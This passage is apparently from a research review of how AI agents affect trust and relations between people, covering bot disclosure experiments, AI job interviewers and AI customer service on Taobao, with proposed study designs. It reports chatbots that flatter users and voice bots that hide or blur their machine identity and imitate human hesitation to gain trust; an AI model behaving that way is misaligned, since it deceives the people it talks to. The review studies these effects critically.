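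The best person to ask about how AI advice affects a quarrel is the one who didn't use the AI. Researchers could recruit pairs of flatmates, siblings or partners who are in the middle of a disagreement, and have one person in each pair discuss it with an AI that agrees with them, a neutral AI, an AI that agrees but also asks how the other person sees things, or a friend of their choice. Including the neutral AI would separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism, and including the AI that asks about the other person would test the suggested mechanism. A month later, the researchers would ask the other person in each pair whether they had received an apology and whether the two were getting on.

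For a yes-or-no outcome such as an apology, the rule of thumb for sample size becomes

pairs per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ (difference)²

where p is the average share who apologise. If 60% apologised after neutral advice and 50% after flattery, p would be 0.55 and the trial would need about 400 pairs per group. That is fewer people than Ibrahim and colleagues recruited, if the researchers tested only flattering and neutral advice at first, but pairs are harder to find than individuals.

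Tone is harder to study because ethics boards are unlikely to let researchers order people to abuse a chatbot for months. Instead, an employer could randomly choose some teams to get an assistant that asks users to rephrase insults before it answers, much like the "politeness mode" that researchers proposed for children. With everyone's consent, raters who didn't know which assistant a team had could score the tone of emails that colleagues sent each other before the change, during it, and after several weeks in which nobody used the assistant.

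If the teams still differed after those weeks, their members would have formed a habit, whereas a difference that disappeared within a day or two would mean carry-over is more like a passing mood. Colleagues of someone who uses AI all day might hardly notice which it was, but changing the assistant would fix a passing mood much more easily than a habit.

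## Do people trust less when the other party is, or may be, a machine?

AI agents can damage trust between people even if nobody picks up habits from them. The human caller who booked a table for Anna aroused suspicion only because the caller could have been a machine.

People can lose trust in an AI agent, in the firm that uses it, or in other people, and one kind of trust can fall without the others. Suppose a bank's AI agent phones a customer about a blocked card. She may doubt what the agent tells her. She may also trust the bank less because she thinks it is too stingy to pay someone to call her. If a bank clerk phones a week later, she may take the clerk for another bot and hang up, in which case trust between people has suffered too.

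### A sales call that opens with disclosure

The best-known experiment on disclosure, *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), predates ChatGPT. Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a highly structured sales call from either a bot or a human worker. Bots that didn't disclose that they were bots sold as much as proficient workers and far more than inexperienced ones. When the bot disclosed what it was before the conversation began, purchases fell by about 80%.

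Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and ended the call sooner. They also thought it less knowledgeable and empathetic, although the bot matched the firm's good salespeople when customers weren't told what it was. So customers were reacting to the disclosure rather than to the quality of the service. But the calls were unsolicited, and customers who wanted to hang up may have welcomed an excuse.

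The penalty was smaller when the bot disclosed its identity later in the call, and among customers who had used AI before. If experience with AI reduces the penalty, the penalty should be smaller now than in 2019, because many more people have used AI.

### Truck drivers and a hesitant dispatcher

*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports a later experiment with 11,000 drivers at YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches trucks with loads. A voice bot phoned the drivers and asked whether they could take a load. The bot told some drivers in its greeting that it was an AI. With others, it hesitated and murmured, using phrases such as "that, uh" and "mm-hmm", much like Duplex's "mhm". Some drivers got both.

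The table uses figures from Xu and colleagues' online appendix. It shows differences in percentage points from a plain-voiced bot that did not disclose.

| Voice | Disclosed as AI? | Drivers who responded | Drivers who showed interest in the load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Yes | −11.1 | +0.8 (could be chance) |
| Hesitant | No | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Hesitant | Yes | +1.8 (could be chance) | +15.0 |

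About 85% of drivers responded to the plain bot, so disclosure reduced its responses by roughly one in eight. But disclosure had no measurable effect on how many drivers were interested in the load, and the true effect plausibly lies between a fall of 2 percentage points and a rise of 4. Perhaps most of the drivers who didn't respond because of the disclosure would have turned the work down anyway.

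With the hesitant voice, disclosure reduced response by only 5.5 points (7.3 − 1.8), half as much as with the plain one. Xu and colleagues attribute the benefit of this voice to trust, and found that drivers were more likely to give information to the more humanlike bot. A firm could therefore obey a disclosure rule and recover much of the lost response by making the agent sound more human.

The disclosure was also easy to miss. The greeting described the bot as "an AI customer service", but the next line in every version was "I am the dispatcher". A driver in a noisy cab might well have heard only the second line.

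The drop from 80% to 13% doesn't show that the penalty has shrunk, because the first figure is based on purchases and the second on responses. Drivers with empty trucks also have a reason to listen to anyone who offers work. The company's follow-up records in the newer experiment end in December 2022, so the drivers took these calls before most people had talked to a language model. Testing whether the penalty has shrunk would require repeating the 2019 sales calls with a similar product and similar customers.

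### A colleague named Johanna

A humanlike agent may win people's trust in a way that serves them less well. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Humanlike AI in the workplace* (2025) describes a study in which white-collar workers in Switzerland wore headsets and dealt with three kinds of AI agent in a virtual office: one that answered in text of 25 words or fewer, a talking robot on the desk, and a life-sized colleague named Johan or Johanna, with a face and ordinary clothes.

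Workers tended to turn towards Johanna when they spoke, and they greeted her and said "please". With the desk robot, most stared at the screen and gave orders such as "explain". One worker kept instructions to the robot short and precise, but expected Johanna to work out what they meant, as a human colleague would.

The researchers call the comfort that people felt with Johanna "relational assurance". In the older research they draw on, assurance means expecting good behaviour "for reasons other than goodwill of the partner", as when people rely on a lift without supposing that it wishes them well. The comfort with Johanna went beyond this, because workers were tolerant and even forgiving when the agent failed to understand them.

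Workers who relied heavily on AI agents, especially humanlike ones, also felt that they lost autonomy and independence, which the researchers call "perceived worthlessness". Lila lost confidence in her own emails, which suggests that a chatbot with no face can have a similar effect. People can therefore come to trust an agent more while trusting their own abilities less, and a firm that measured only their trust in the agent would consider it a success.

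Other workers found Johanna unsettling. The interviews can't show how common any of these feelings were. The three agents also differed in voice, body and length of answer, so the face may not be the cause of any benefit. The novelty of meeting Johanna in a headset would fade with repeated use.

### What a bot suggests about the firm

Customers can think an agent is competent and still resent the company for using it. In the first of three studies in *The impact of providing non human identity cues about sales agent*, people trusted a firm less, liked it less and were less willing to buy when it disclosed that its sales agent was artificial. The agent did the same faultless job either way. In the second study, the effect disappeared when people had a strong sense of "social presence", the feeling of being with someone.

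*More Than a Bot?* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which customers who knew they had dealt with a chatbot rated the service worse because they took the chatbot as a sign of cost-cutting. Their suspicion is reasonable, given that LimeChat tells firms they will never have to hire again. But cost-cutting doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the problem went away when customers felt a stronger sense of social presence, even though a more personable chatbot saves the firm just as much money.

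Gnewuch and colleagues then tested the reverse disclosure, telling customers that humans were helping a chatbot. A telecommunications company's chatbot introduced itself as "Lisa, an automated chatbot", so every customer knew it was a bot. But they didn't know that employees read and answered the messages it couldn't handle. In a February 2019 experiment with 8,966 customers, the researchers randomly varied whether the company told them about these employees, either at the start or when one stepped in.

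Customers who learned at the start that a person might read their messages wrote 8.75 words per message, compared with 7.12 among those who never learned it. They also wrote more natural sentences. In a second experiment with 288 people, the researchers traced much of this to a wish to make a good impression, which people apparently feel less strongly with a bot.

This extra effort made more work for the staff, who sent about 1.03 messages per chat instead of 0.74. Lisa passed them any message that it could not classify with more than 95% confidence, and it handled natural sentences worse than keywords. A current language model would handle a long sentence easily, so telling customers about the staff should create less extra work today. Customers who were told were no happier, though, and their messages were slightly more negative in tone, perhaps because complaining is more satisfying when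 the listener can feel sorry.

### People whom customers take for bots

A bad chatbot can also make a customer lose trust in a human worker. Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas studied more than 250,000 chats by 138 customer service workers over a year, as the company gave them software that suggested replies. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, the workers answered 22% faster, and their messages scored higher for empathy.

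Customers who had just come from a chatbot that failed suspected that they were still talking to a bot when a human worker replied very quickly. A slower reply helped restore their trust and improved their mood.

A pause thus became a sign of being human, but it is very easy to fake. The company could tell its staff to wait ten seconds, and could just as easily make the chatbot do the same. YunYou's bot already imitates hesitation by saying "uh". As agents copy more of these signs, customers will find it harder to tell people from machines, and a quick, polite worker may have no way to prove that a person is typing.

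### Real and suspected use of AI

Friends and colleagues know that a person sent the message, so the question is usually whether that person wrote it. The classic experiment, reported in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023), paired strangers to discuss a policy issue by text for about seven minutes. It randomly assigned who could use "smart replies", the short ready-made answers that email programs offer, and nobody could see whether the other person had them.

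Some people ignored the suggestions, and those who used them may have been friendlier or lazier to begin with. To get round this, the researchers relied only on the random part, which was whether the partner had smart replies available. In its simplest form, the calculation is

effect of use = difference in ratings of the partner ÷ difference in the share of smart replies the partner sent

where both differences compare partners who had smart replies with partners who did not. People felt closer to partners who used more smart replies, and rated them as more cooperative. The suggestions leaned towards cheerfulness, and people also wrote more positively themselves when their partner used them. A second experiment, with 291 pairs, was less encouraging. Google's suggestions did not make conversations significantly more positive than having no suggestions at all.

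By contrast, the more people believed that their partner had used smart replies, the less cooperative they thought the partner was and the less close they felt, regardless of whether the partner had actually used them. People were also poor at guessing. The correlation between suspected and actual use was only 0.22, where 1 would mean perfect guesses and 0 would mean guesses no better than chance.

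However, suspicion was not randomly assigned. People may have disliked a brusque partner first and then decided that such dull messages must have come from a machine. So while the benefit of actual use is a causal finding, the apparent harm from suspicion may partly reflect this earlier dislike.

Other research makes it more likely that AI use itself lowers trust. *Social Media Clones* (Liu, Shirvani and colleagues, 2025) describes one experiment in which people trusted the writers of emails less after learning that an AI had been involved, and another in which people mistrusted Airbnb profiles they believed an AI had written. Rubin and colleagues' finding that people value comfort less when they suspect AI use also supports this view. However, *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) reaches the conclusion stated in its title, and *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues,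 2026) reports that Alibaba customers gave support staff higher ratings when the staff used AI-suggested messages.

People who use AI for their own messages seem fairly forgiving when others do the same. In interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), a few called it a shortcut or perfunctory, but most saw it as effort. One participant, Kelly, nearly cried when she discovered that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her. But her mother had wanted advice on getting closer to her, which is rather different from having an AI write a "thinking of you" message. The interviews also left out people who refuse to use AI, who would probably judge more harshly.

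### When ChatGPT decides for the other player

People risk no money when they rate how much they trust someone, so it helps to see what they do when trust can cost them money. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five standard games in pairs for real payment. In the trust game, for instance, one player chooses whether to trust the other with money, and the other chooses how much to give back. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate, but each is tempted to cheat.

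In some pairs, ChatGPT took over one player's decision. That player still received the winnings, so anyone who cheated ChatGPT was cheating a person.

| What players did | Partner decided | ChatGPT decided for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the partner, in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated, in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt, where cheating gains nothing if the other cooperates | 76% | 70% |

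Part of this is ordinary caution, since players rated the AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than humans. But they also gave back less money when ChatGPT had made the first move, even though giving money back involves no risk once the other side has moved. Players seem to have cared less about treating the partner fairly when they dealt with them through a machine, and they said so in a questionnaire afterwards.

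Letting players personalise ChatGPT by answering seven questions about their character did not help. Players who had used ChatGPT before did not react significantly better than those who had not, which counts against the hope expressed in 2019 that the penalty will fade as people get used to AI.

The most surprising result is that players who knew only that their partner might have handed the decision to ChatGPT behaved about as generously as players who knew that a human had decided. They did so even though they expected many partners to use ChatGPT. That expectation was correct, since people handed over 41% of decisions when they could do it in secret. On this evidence, the mere possibility of dealing with a machine does little harm.

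The design may exaggerate the contrast. Players who were told when their partner used AI made two decisions, one in case a human decided and one in case ChatGPT did. Asking people twice encourages them to give different answers. Players who weren't told made only one decision and may never have thought about the machine. A fairer test would give each player one partner and one decision.

### Does honesty cost more than concealment?

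These findings suggest that a firm or person who discloses the use of AI risks losing trust in that conversation. Concealing it avoids that loss for now, but if the truth comes out, people may stop trusting everybody, including those who never used AI.

Good evidence suggests that people trust less when they know the other party is a machine, though the size of the drop varies greatly. Disclosure made the 2019 sales calls far less effective. At YunYou, it reduced responses somewhat but had no measurable effect on interest in the company's loads. In the games, open use of ChatGPT reduced trust by 12 points.

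The second half contains two claims. The first is that people who discover the concealment trust the concealer less. Participants in the study by Gnewuch and colleagues said they would feel fooled by a firm that deliberately hid its human staff, and would lose trust in it. These are predictions of their own feelings, not observations of their behavior, but they agree with the email experiment and with common sense.

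The evidence is much weaker for the other claim, that the damage spreads to everyone else. Customers did transfer their suspicion of a failed chatbot to the worker who took over, but both represented the same company. Liu and colleagues interviewed 32 social media users about AI "clones" that would post and chat on a person's behalf, and let some of them talk to a clone of a friend. The interviews suggested more scepticism across the community, but most of the clones were hypothetical. The games are the best evidence against a general loss of trust, since players who expected secret delegation remained trusting. But no player found out that a partner had deceived them, and that discovery is what is supposed to reduce trust.

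If distrust does spread to other callers, firms would have too little reason to be honest. Suppose a company gets 1,100 extra responses from 10,000 calls by concealing that the caller is a machine, about the gain at YunYou with a plain voice. The remaining numbers are invented. If 500 people find out and each ignores the company's next two calls, it loses 1,000 responses and still comes out ahead. If each also hangs up on one call from somebody else, such as a clinic, the total loss is 1,500, more than the company gained, but the company bears only 1,000 of it. This harm to other callers is the best argument for disclosure laws, which could make sense even if every customer reacted badly to disclosure.

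### An experiment on being found out

Adding a second round to Dvorak and colleagues' trust game could test whether distrust spreads. In the first round, each player would have a partner who decides in person, one who openly lets ChatGPT decide, or one who does so secretly. Players in the third group would learn afterwards that ChatGPT had decided. Everyone would then play the second round with a new human partner who had done nothing wrong.

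If players trusted the new partner less after any contact with ChatGPT, the cause would be the machine, but if they did so only after the secret version, it would be the deception. Even a drop of 4 percentage points, a third of what Dvorak and colleagues found, would matter if it affected every conversation with a stranger. By the rule of thumb for yes-or-no outcomes, detecting a fall from 74% to 70% takes about 2,000 people per group, or 6,000 in total. That would be affordable, though roughly twice the size of their main experiment.

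A field test would also be worthwhile, because strangers in a game have little to lose. Where the law allows it, a company could have its voice agent disclose that it is a machine at either the start or the end of each call, chosen at random. Luo and colleagues found that late disclosure was better for sales, but customers who have just agreed to buy something may dislike learning that a machine sold it to them. A month later, human employees would phone all the customers without knowing which kind of call each had received. The company would record how many customers stayed on the line and how many began by asking whether they were talking to a real person.

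## What happens when AI agents take over conversations from staff?

Two large field experiments randomly assigned some of the staff's conversations to AI agents, and the results seem to conflict. In the Philippines, job applicants interviewed by an AI did slightly better than those interviewed by a recruiter. On Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform, customers gave clearly lower ratings to chats assigned to an AI agent. In both experiments, people had something at stake and human workers stayed involved.

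### An interviewer called Anna

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications for entry-level jobs in the Philippines, of which 67,056 were eligible. About 40,000 of these were randomly assigned to an AI voice agent called Anna, 13,600 to a human recruiter, and 13,400 to a choice between the two.

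Anna told applicants at the start of the call that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision. It followed the same guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics, and could ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a half-hour test of English and reasoning. A recruiter reviewed the recording, transcript and test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

An earlier version of the paper, by Jabarian and Henkel (2025), gives these results:

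| Share of all applicants who | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| received a job offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| were still employed a month later | 5.42% | 4.62% |

The firm made about one more job offer per hundred applicants after AI interviews, an increase of 12%. The groups were so large that the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Only 15% of the firm's recruiters had predicted more offers, and 61% had expected the AI interviews to be worse.

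More of the people interviewed by AI turned up for work, but once there they were no likelier to stay for 30 days than those interviewed by humans. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* says that, among people who started work, the AI group was 6% more likely to stay, but that figure applies to everyone who accepted an offer. The paper's counts show that 2,172 of 2,653 starters stayed in the AI group and 626 of 763 in the human group, which is 82% in both. The 2026 version adds that starters interviewed by AI were no less productive, a result that *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, calls "narrower".

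### Better interviews or kinder judges?

Jabarian and Henkel think Anna drew out more of what recruiters need to know. Its interviews covered a median of nine topics, compared with five for the recruiters. Recruiters cut about a quarter of their interviews short because the applicant failed a requirement, such as living close enough, while Anna did this in about 7%. They call Anna's advantage "controlled variance", meaning that Anna asked everyone much the same things but still responded to what each person said, which a recruiter may not manage late in a shift.

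Another possible explanation is that recruiters are more lenient about interviews they did not conduct. In the human interviews, the recruiter who interviewed an applicant also judged that applicant, whereas recruiters took no part in the AI interviews they judged. They scored Anna's interviews a little higher (2.01 against 1.90 out of 3), almost entirely because they gave more 2s and fewer 1s, even though Anna's applicants did no better on the reasoning test and slightly worse in English. The firm could have tested this explanation by having some recruiters judge interviews conducted by a colleague.

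The recruiters seem to have been a little wary of the AI interviews, since they gave the interview scores less weight and relied more on the English test. If they were too lenient, it did little harm, because the extra hires were as likely to stay as the others.

Anna didn't speed up hiring. Among people hired after a telephone interview, the median wait for the interview fell from about half a day to a third of a day, but recruiters then took a median of 6.7 days to decide, compared with 2.6 days when they had done the interview themselves. Anna may not have saved money either. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 where wages are low and $6.37 where they are high, while an AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03. Firms in rich countries therefore have a much stronger financial reason to replace their interviewers than firms in low-wage cities such as Manila.

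### What applicants made of it

Applicants were about equally willing to recommend the firm whether the AI agent Anna or a recruiter interviewed them (8.97 out of 10 with Anna, 8.84 with a recruiter). They found the interview with Anna less natural, but no more stressful. Gender discrimination was reported by 3.3% of those Anna interviewed and 6.0% of those a recruiter interviewed. Only 14% of those invited completed the survey, and people may be polite about a firm that could hire them. However, applicants who already knew the firm's decision gave much the same answers as those still waiting.

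The agent had technical problems in 7% of AI interviews, and in 5% the applicant refused to go on talking to an AI.

When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI, Anna. Convenience was probably a large part of the reason, because Anna was available at any hour, including straight after the invitation. Anna also phoned applicants who had not yet chosen, explained how it worked and asked which they preferred. This may have persuaded some to choose the AI. But 69% of applicants who came to a recruitment office in person also chose it, so convenience is unlikely to be the only reason.

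The other 22% chose a human recruiter. Only 5% refused to continue when they had no choice, so most people who would have preferred a recruiter presumably accepted Anna because they wanted the job. A firm that counts only refusals will underestimate how many people would have preferred a recruiter.

Letting applicants choose between an AI and a human recruiter can also hurt some of them. Applicants who picked the AI had lower test scores, on average, than those who picked a recruiter. In a follow-up described in Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi used data from the experiment to model what happens if firms treat the choice as a sign of ability. In the model, firms and strong applicants gained, but weak applicants were worse off than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random.

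Applicants may be less willing to talk to an AI when doing so adds a step to the process. *Better Together* (2025) reports a field experiment in which applicants had to spend 30 to 40 minutes with an AI before a recruiter looked at their application, and only about a quarter of those invited finished. Anna's success is also little evidence about the interviews in *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), where applicants submit their answers to a website and nobody responds.

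The recruitment firm supplied the data but had no part in the analysis. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the firm after the study ended. He has cautioned that voice AI currently works best for high-volume, structured jobs.

### A customer service agent under supervision

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats on Taobao in August 2024. For the second half of the month, 302 workers supervised an AI agent that answered customers with standard problems, while handling their other chats as usual. They could take over the agent's chats at any time, and monitoring software also required a handover when it detected trouble. The other 345 workers handled all their chats themselves.

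Alibaba, which owns Taobao, labelled every chat in both groups as suitable or unsuitable for the AI, so the researchers could compare similar chats across the groups. Only 5.8% were suitable. The table compares the workers who had the AI agent with those who didn't.

| Chats | Length | Customer rating (1 to 5) | Repeat contact within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable for the AI | −15% | −0.41 | +2.3 points (could be chance) |
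| All other chats | −2% | +0.09 | +0.2 points (could be chance) |
| All chats together | −3% | +0.06 (could be chance) | +0.3 points (could be chance) |

The drop of 0.41 is about 0.23 SD, which is small to medium by the usual convention. Repeat contacts matter because a customer who comes back about the same problem probably didn't get it solved the first time. Repeat contacts did not rise reliably in the main analysis, which compares workers day by day. But when Wang and colleagues compared workers hour by hour, they found a statistically significant rise in repeat contacts for chats suitable for the AI, so the agent may have left a few more problems unsolved.

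### When a worker takes over

The AI agent started 11,069 chats, and workers took over about two-thirds of them. Wang and colleagues matched each one with a similar chat that a worker had handled from beginning to end without the AI.

| How the chat went | Share of AI chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software ordered a handover because the problem was beyond the AI | 44% | +21% | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
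| Software ordered a handover because the customer was frustrated | 9% | +50% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| The worker decided to take over | 12% | +10% | −3 points (could be chance) | −0.52 |
| No handover | 35% | −48% | No reliable difference | −0.86 |

(The paper gives the last fall in length as 64.6%, but that is a difference in logarithms, which works out at 48%.)

Handover to a worker worked well for technical failures. These usually appeared early, while the customer was still fairly calm. The worker then handled 65% of the exchange on average, so the customer mostly got human service after a short delay and rated it accordingly.

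Frustrated customers reached a worker much later, often after several useless exchanges with the AI. By then the worker had to improve the customer's mood as well as solve the problem. Workers also put less effort into these chats. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical failure, and were slower to reply. They asked fewer questions, proposed fewer solutions and showed less initiative, though they were about as sympathetic.

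Wang and colleagues attribute this to learned helplessness, the psychological term for giving up when effort seems to make no difference. A worker who takes over from a failed AI may see a furious customer, expect a bad rating whatever they do, and turn to another chat. Workers typically had about three chats open at once, and they earned a quality bonus on chats unsuitable for AI but apparently not on the others. The bonus gave them another reason to put their effort elsewhere, but it can't explain why they tried harder after technical failures, since those chats were paid the same way.

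A drop of about one message in ten seems too small to account for nearly a whole point on a five-point scale. The AI probably didn't cause all of that difference. The researchers matched chats on 12 characteristics of the customer, the worker and the chat, but they couldn't match on how angry the customer would have been with a human. The software picked out these chats because the customer was frustrated, while the comparison chats include many calm customers. A customer furious about a lost parcel might have given a human worker a bad rating too.

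The same problem affects the comparison with handovers that workers chose to make. These came earlier than handovers for frustrated customers and did less damage, which suggests that early handover helps. But workers may have picked the chats they could still save.

### Most of the lost goodwill came from quiet chats

Angry customers account for less of the fall in ratings than the paper's emphasis on them suggests. Multiplying each group's share of the chats by its change in rating gives its contribution to the average:

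no handover: 0.35 × 0.86 ≈ 0.30 points

frustrated customer: 0.09 × 0.93 ≈ 0.08 points

worker's own decision: 0.12 × 0.52 ≈ 0.06 points

Technical failures add almost nothing, so the total loss is about 0.45 points, close to the 0.41 in the main analysis. If customers in each group were about equally likely to leave a rating, two-thirds of the loss came from chats that the AI finished alone. In those chats, nobody got angry enough to set off the software, and customers came back with the same problem no more often than after talking to a human, but they liked the service less. The matching probably understates this loss, because the chats that needed no handover were presumably the easy ones.

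Wang and colleagues suspect that the agent's style of communication is to blame. If they are right, better handover would fix only part of the problem, and the agent itself would need to be more pleasant to deal with. Alibaba built this agent in May 2024, and it could handle only a small set of standard problems. A current model may well be more pleasant, should fail less often and might notice irritation sooner. But some chats will still go wrong, and workers who take them over will start with a customer who is already irritated.

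### Why the other chats improved

While the AI dealt with routine questions, workers paid more attention to their other customers. They switched away from these customers' chats slightly less often and spent about six seconds less away from each one. Ratings for these chats rose by 0.09 points. The gain is tiny, but these chats made up 94% of the total, so it offset the loss on the rest. An average over all customers would therefore show no harm, even though those who got the AI were clearly less satisfied.

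This makes it harder to decide whether staff should supervise the AI full-time or also serve customers themselves. Full-time supervisors might spot trouble sooner and step in more willingly. But they would spend their days with customers whom the AI had already annoyed, which could wear them out, and they might forget how to handle an ordinary chat. Other customers would also lose the benefit if the supervisors no longer served them. Wang and colleagues do not recommend one arrangement over the other.

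### Helping staff instead of replacing them

Earlier in 2024, Alibaba had tested an AI assistant for human workers on the same platform. In this experiment, by Ni and colleagues, the assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it, and the worker decided what to send. About half of the 5,940 workers in the study, all with less than a year in the job, got the assistant for four weeks.

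Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.04 points and shortened chats by 1%, but customers came back with the same problem just as often as before. Workers used the assistant in only about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using its suggestions in every chat, rather than never, would raise ratings by 0.18 points.

Repeat contacts changed little in both Alibaba experiments, but ratings rose in the one where a worker stayed in the conversation and fell in the one where the AI took over. This fits the idea that customers value dealing with a person, separately from getting their problem solved. But the experiments also differed in their chats, workers and software, and nobody randomly assigned customers to one approach or the other.

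With the assistant, the fifth of workers who had previously been rated highest received lower ratings, and more of their customers came back within three days. When these workers used the assistant, they spent longer away from each chat and were slower to reply later on, so it seems to have interrupted a routine that already worked.

When workers used the assistant, customers also wrote shorter and simpler messages, sent fewer pictures, and more often replied with a brief confirmation. This is probably because customers have little to explain when a worker guesses their problem correctly, rather than because AI makes conversation mechanical even when a human is on the other end.

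### Why the two experiments differ

Applicants want a fair chance to present themselves, and an agent that patiently asks all the questions can give them that. Customers want somebody to fix something that has already gone wrong. A recruiter can still make sense of the recording later if the agent doesn't understand an applicant's answer about night shifts, but a customer whose refund went to a closed account has to explain the problem again, with growing irritation, when the agent doesn't understand it.

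The human workers' roles also differed. Taobao's workers had to take over live conversations that were going badly, while PSG's recruiters came in after the conversation, had time to think, and did not have to calm anyone down. PSG's applicants also knew from the start that a person would make the decision. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, two other studies found that applicants rejected by an AI reacted better to the employer when a human manager reviewed the decision.

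The results contrast partly because the researchers measured different things. The favorable interview results are mainly about offers and employment, while the unfavorable Taobao results are about ratings. The two are closer on similar measures. Practical outcomes with AI were slightly better in the interviews and about the same on Taobao, and people in both settings found the AI worse to talk to in at least some respects. Applicants called it less natural but still recommended the firm. Taobao's customers didn't need to impress anyone, so they were free to give it lower ratings.

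The technology may also have mattered, since PSG tested its agent about seven months after Taobao did, while models were improving fast. But the two conversations had different purposes, and a better model alone wouldn't change that.

### Shouting "human"

Survey results also suggest that many customers avoid company chatbots. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March and found that only 27% would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 49% in the same survey said they would have been willing to use a chatbot the last time they needed help, but only 7% had used one. It also reports that 87% thought access to a human was essential when companies use AI in customer service.

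The 7% is close to the 8% that Gartner (2023) found three years earlier, although chatbots had improved greatly in between. Customers who gave up on an older chatbot may never have learned that newer ones are better. The two surveys may have reached different groups of people, so the only safe conclusion is that use did not grow much.

Gartner also found that customers were about three times as likely to have used an outside AI tool for their problem as the company's own chatbot. An outside assistant can explain someone's rights or draft a complaint, and it isn't designed to protect the company's money, though it can't issue a refund. This supports the view that much of customers' objection is to the company rather than to AI itself.

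Gartner sells research and advice to customer service managers, among others, so it benefits if they believe chatbots are hard to get right. It also reports no comparable figure for human agents. In a survey by the software company Verint, reported in Chain Store Age's *Study*, 79% said they would switch to a competitor after a single bad experience of any kind. If customers are that unforgiving in general, Gartner's 27% may not be especially low. People also tend to say they would switch more often than they actually do, because switching takes effort.

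Parloa (2026), which sells AI agents for customer service, commissioned a survey of 1,001 US adults about their frustrations. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that more than half had tried to get past a bot, and that 43.9% of those had shouted "human" or "person". According to the article's summary, most Americans do this, but 43.9% of a little over half is closer to a quarter of respondents. In the same survey, 17% resorted to swearing.

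Not all of this is anger at AI, because in many telephone systems saying "human" is the quickest way to reach one. The survey also covered older technology, and 93% of respondents said that automated phone menus do not consistently solve their problems. Yet 85% would probably accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. Both findings suit Parloa, which profits if firms conclude that their present systems are failing and that they need better ones.

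That last answer agrees with the Verint survey, in which customers objected to AI that left their problem unsolved rather than to AI itself. But the Taobao results suggest that solving the problem isn't quite enough, and people answering a survey may not realise how much the way they are served will affect them.

### Firms that brought people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, but it kept the AI assistant.

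The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed course for a different reason. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer calls. The Finance Sector Union challenged the cuts and said the number of calls was rising. In August the bank admitted it had been wrong to call the jobs redundant and apologised to the staff. The dispute was over how many calls were left for people to answer, so it is weak evidence of what customers thought of the bot.

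Two cases can't show how often firms change their minds, especially since the news covers public reversals but not firms that quietly let their queues grow. Stacker's *Why 74% of AI customer service chatbots are pulled offline after launch* (2026) suggests that failure is common, based on a survey of 2,527 decision-makers at large organisations. But it describes chatbots that firms took offline and then restarted, which sounds more like repair than a return to human staff.

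### How to find out when replacement does harm

The Taobao experiment randomly assigned workers and then compared chats that had turned out differently. A better test would randomly assign customers as each chat begins, before anyone has had a chance to get angry. They would get one of four services:

- Some would talk to a human worker.
- Some would talk to a worker who gets suggestions from an AI.
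- Some would talk to an AI agent and could switch to a worker whenever they asked, as Spain's new law requires.
- Some would talk to the same AI agent but reach a worker only when software detected a problem.

Researchers should analyse simple questions, such as where a parcel is, separately from grievances, such as a refused refund. If the purpose of the conversation explains the difference between the two field experiments, replacing staff should do little harm for simple questions and much more for grievances.

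Ratings alone would not be enough, since only 17% of Taobao's customers left one and annoyed customers may be more likely to do so. The firm could call a random sample of customers a week later to ask whether they got what they were owed. It should also check whether customers who had been stuck with the AI were ruder or more suspicious the next time they dealt with a human worker. If so, replacing staff would have damaged relations beyond the original chat. The researchers could also record how hard workers tried after a handover, how exhausted they felt, and how many quit.

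Detecting a difference of 0.1 SD in ratings takes about 1,600 rated chats per group, by the rule of thumb for sample sizes. With 17% of customers leaving a rating, that is roughly 9,400 chats per group, or 75,000 in total for four services and two kinds of problem. Taobao handles up to a million chats a day at peak times, so it could collect the ratings within days, but following workers and repeat customers would take months.

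The most useful comparison would be between a human worker and the AI agent when it transfers customers to a person on request. If customers still rated the AI lower even when it had solved their problem, they would be missing something about the staff themselves. If they rated the two equally, the harm would come mainly from being unable to reach a person, and firms could fix that while keeping their agents.

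## When people and AI agents turn hostile to each other

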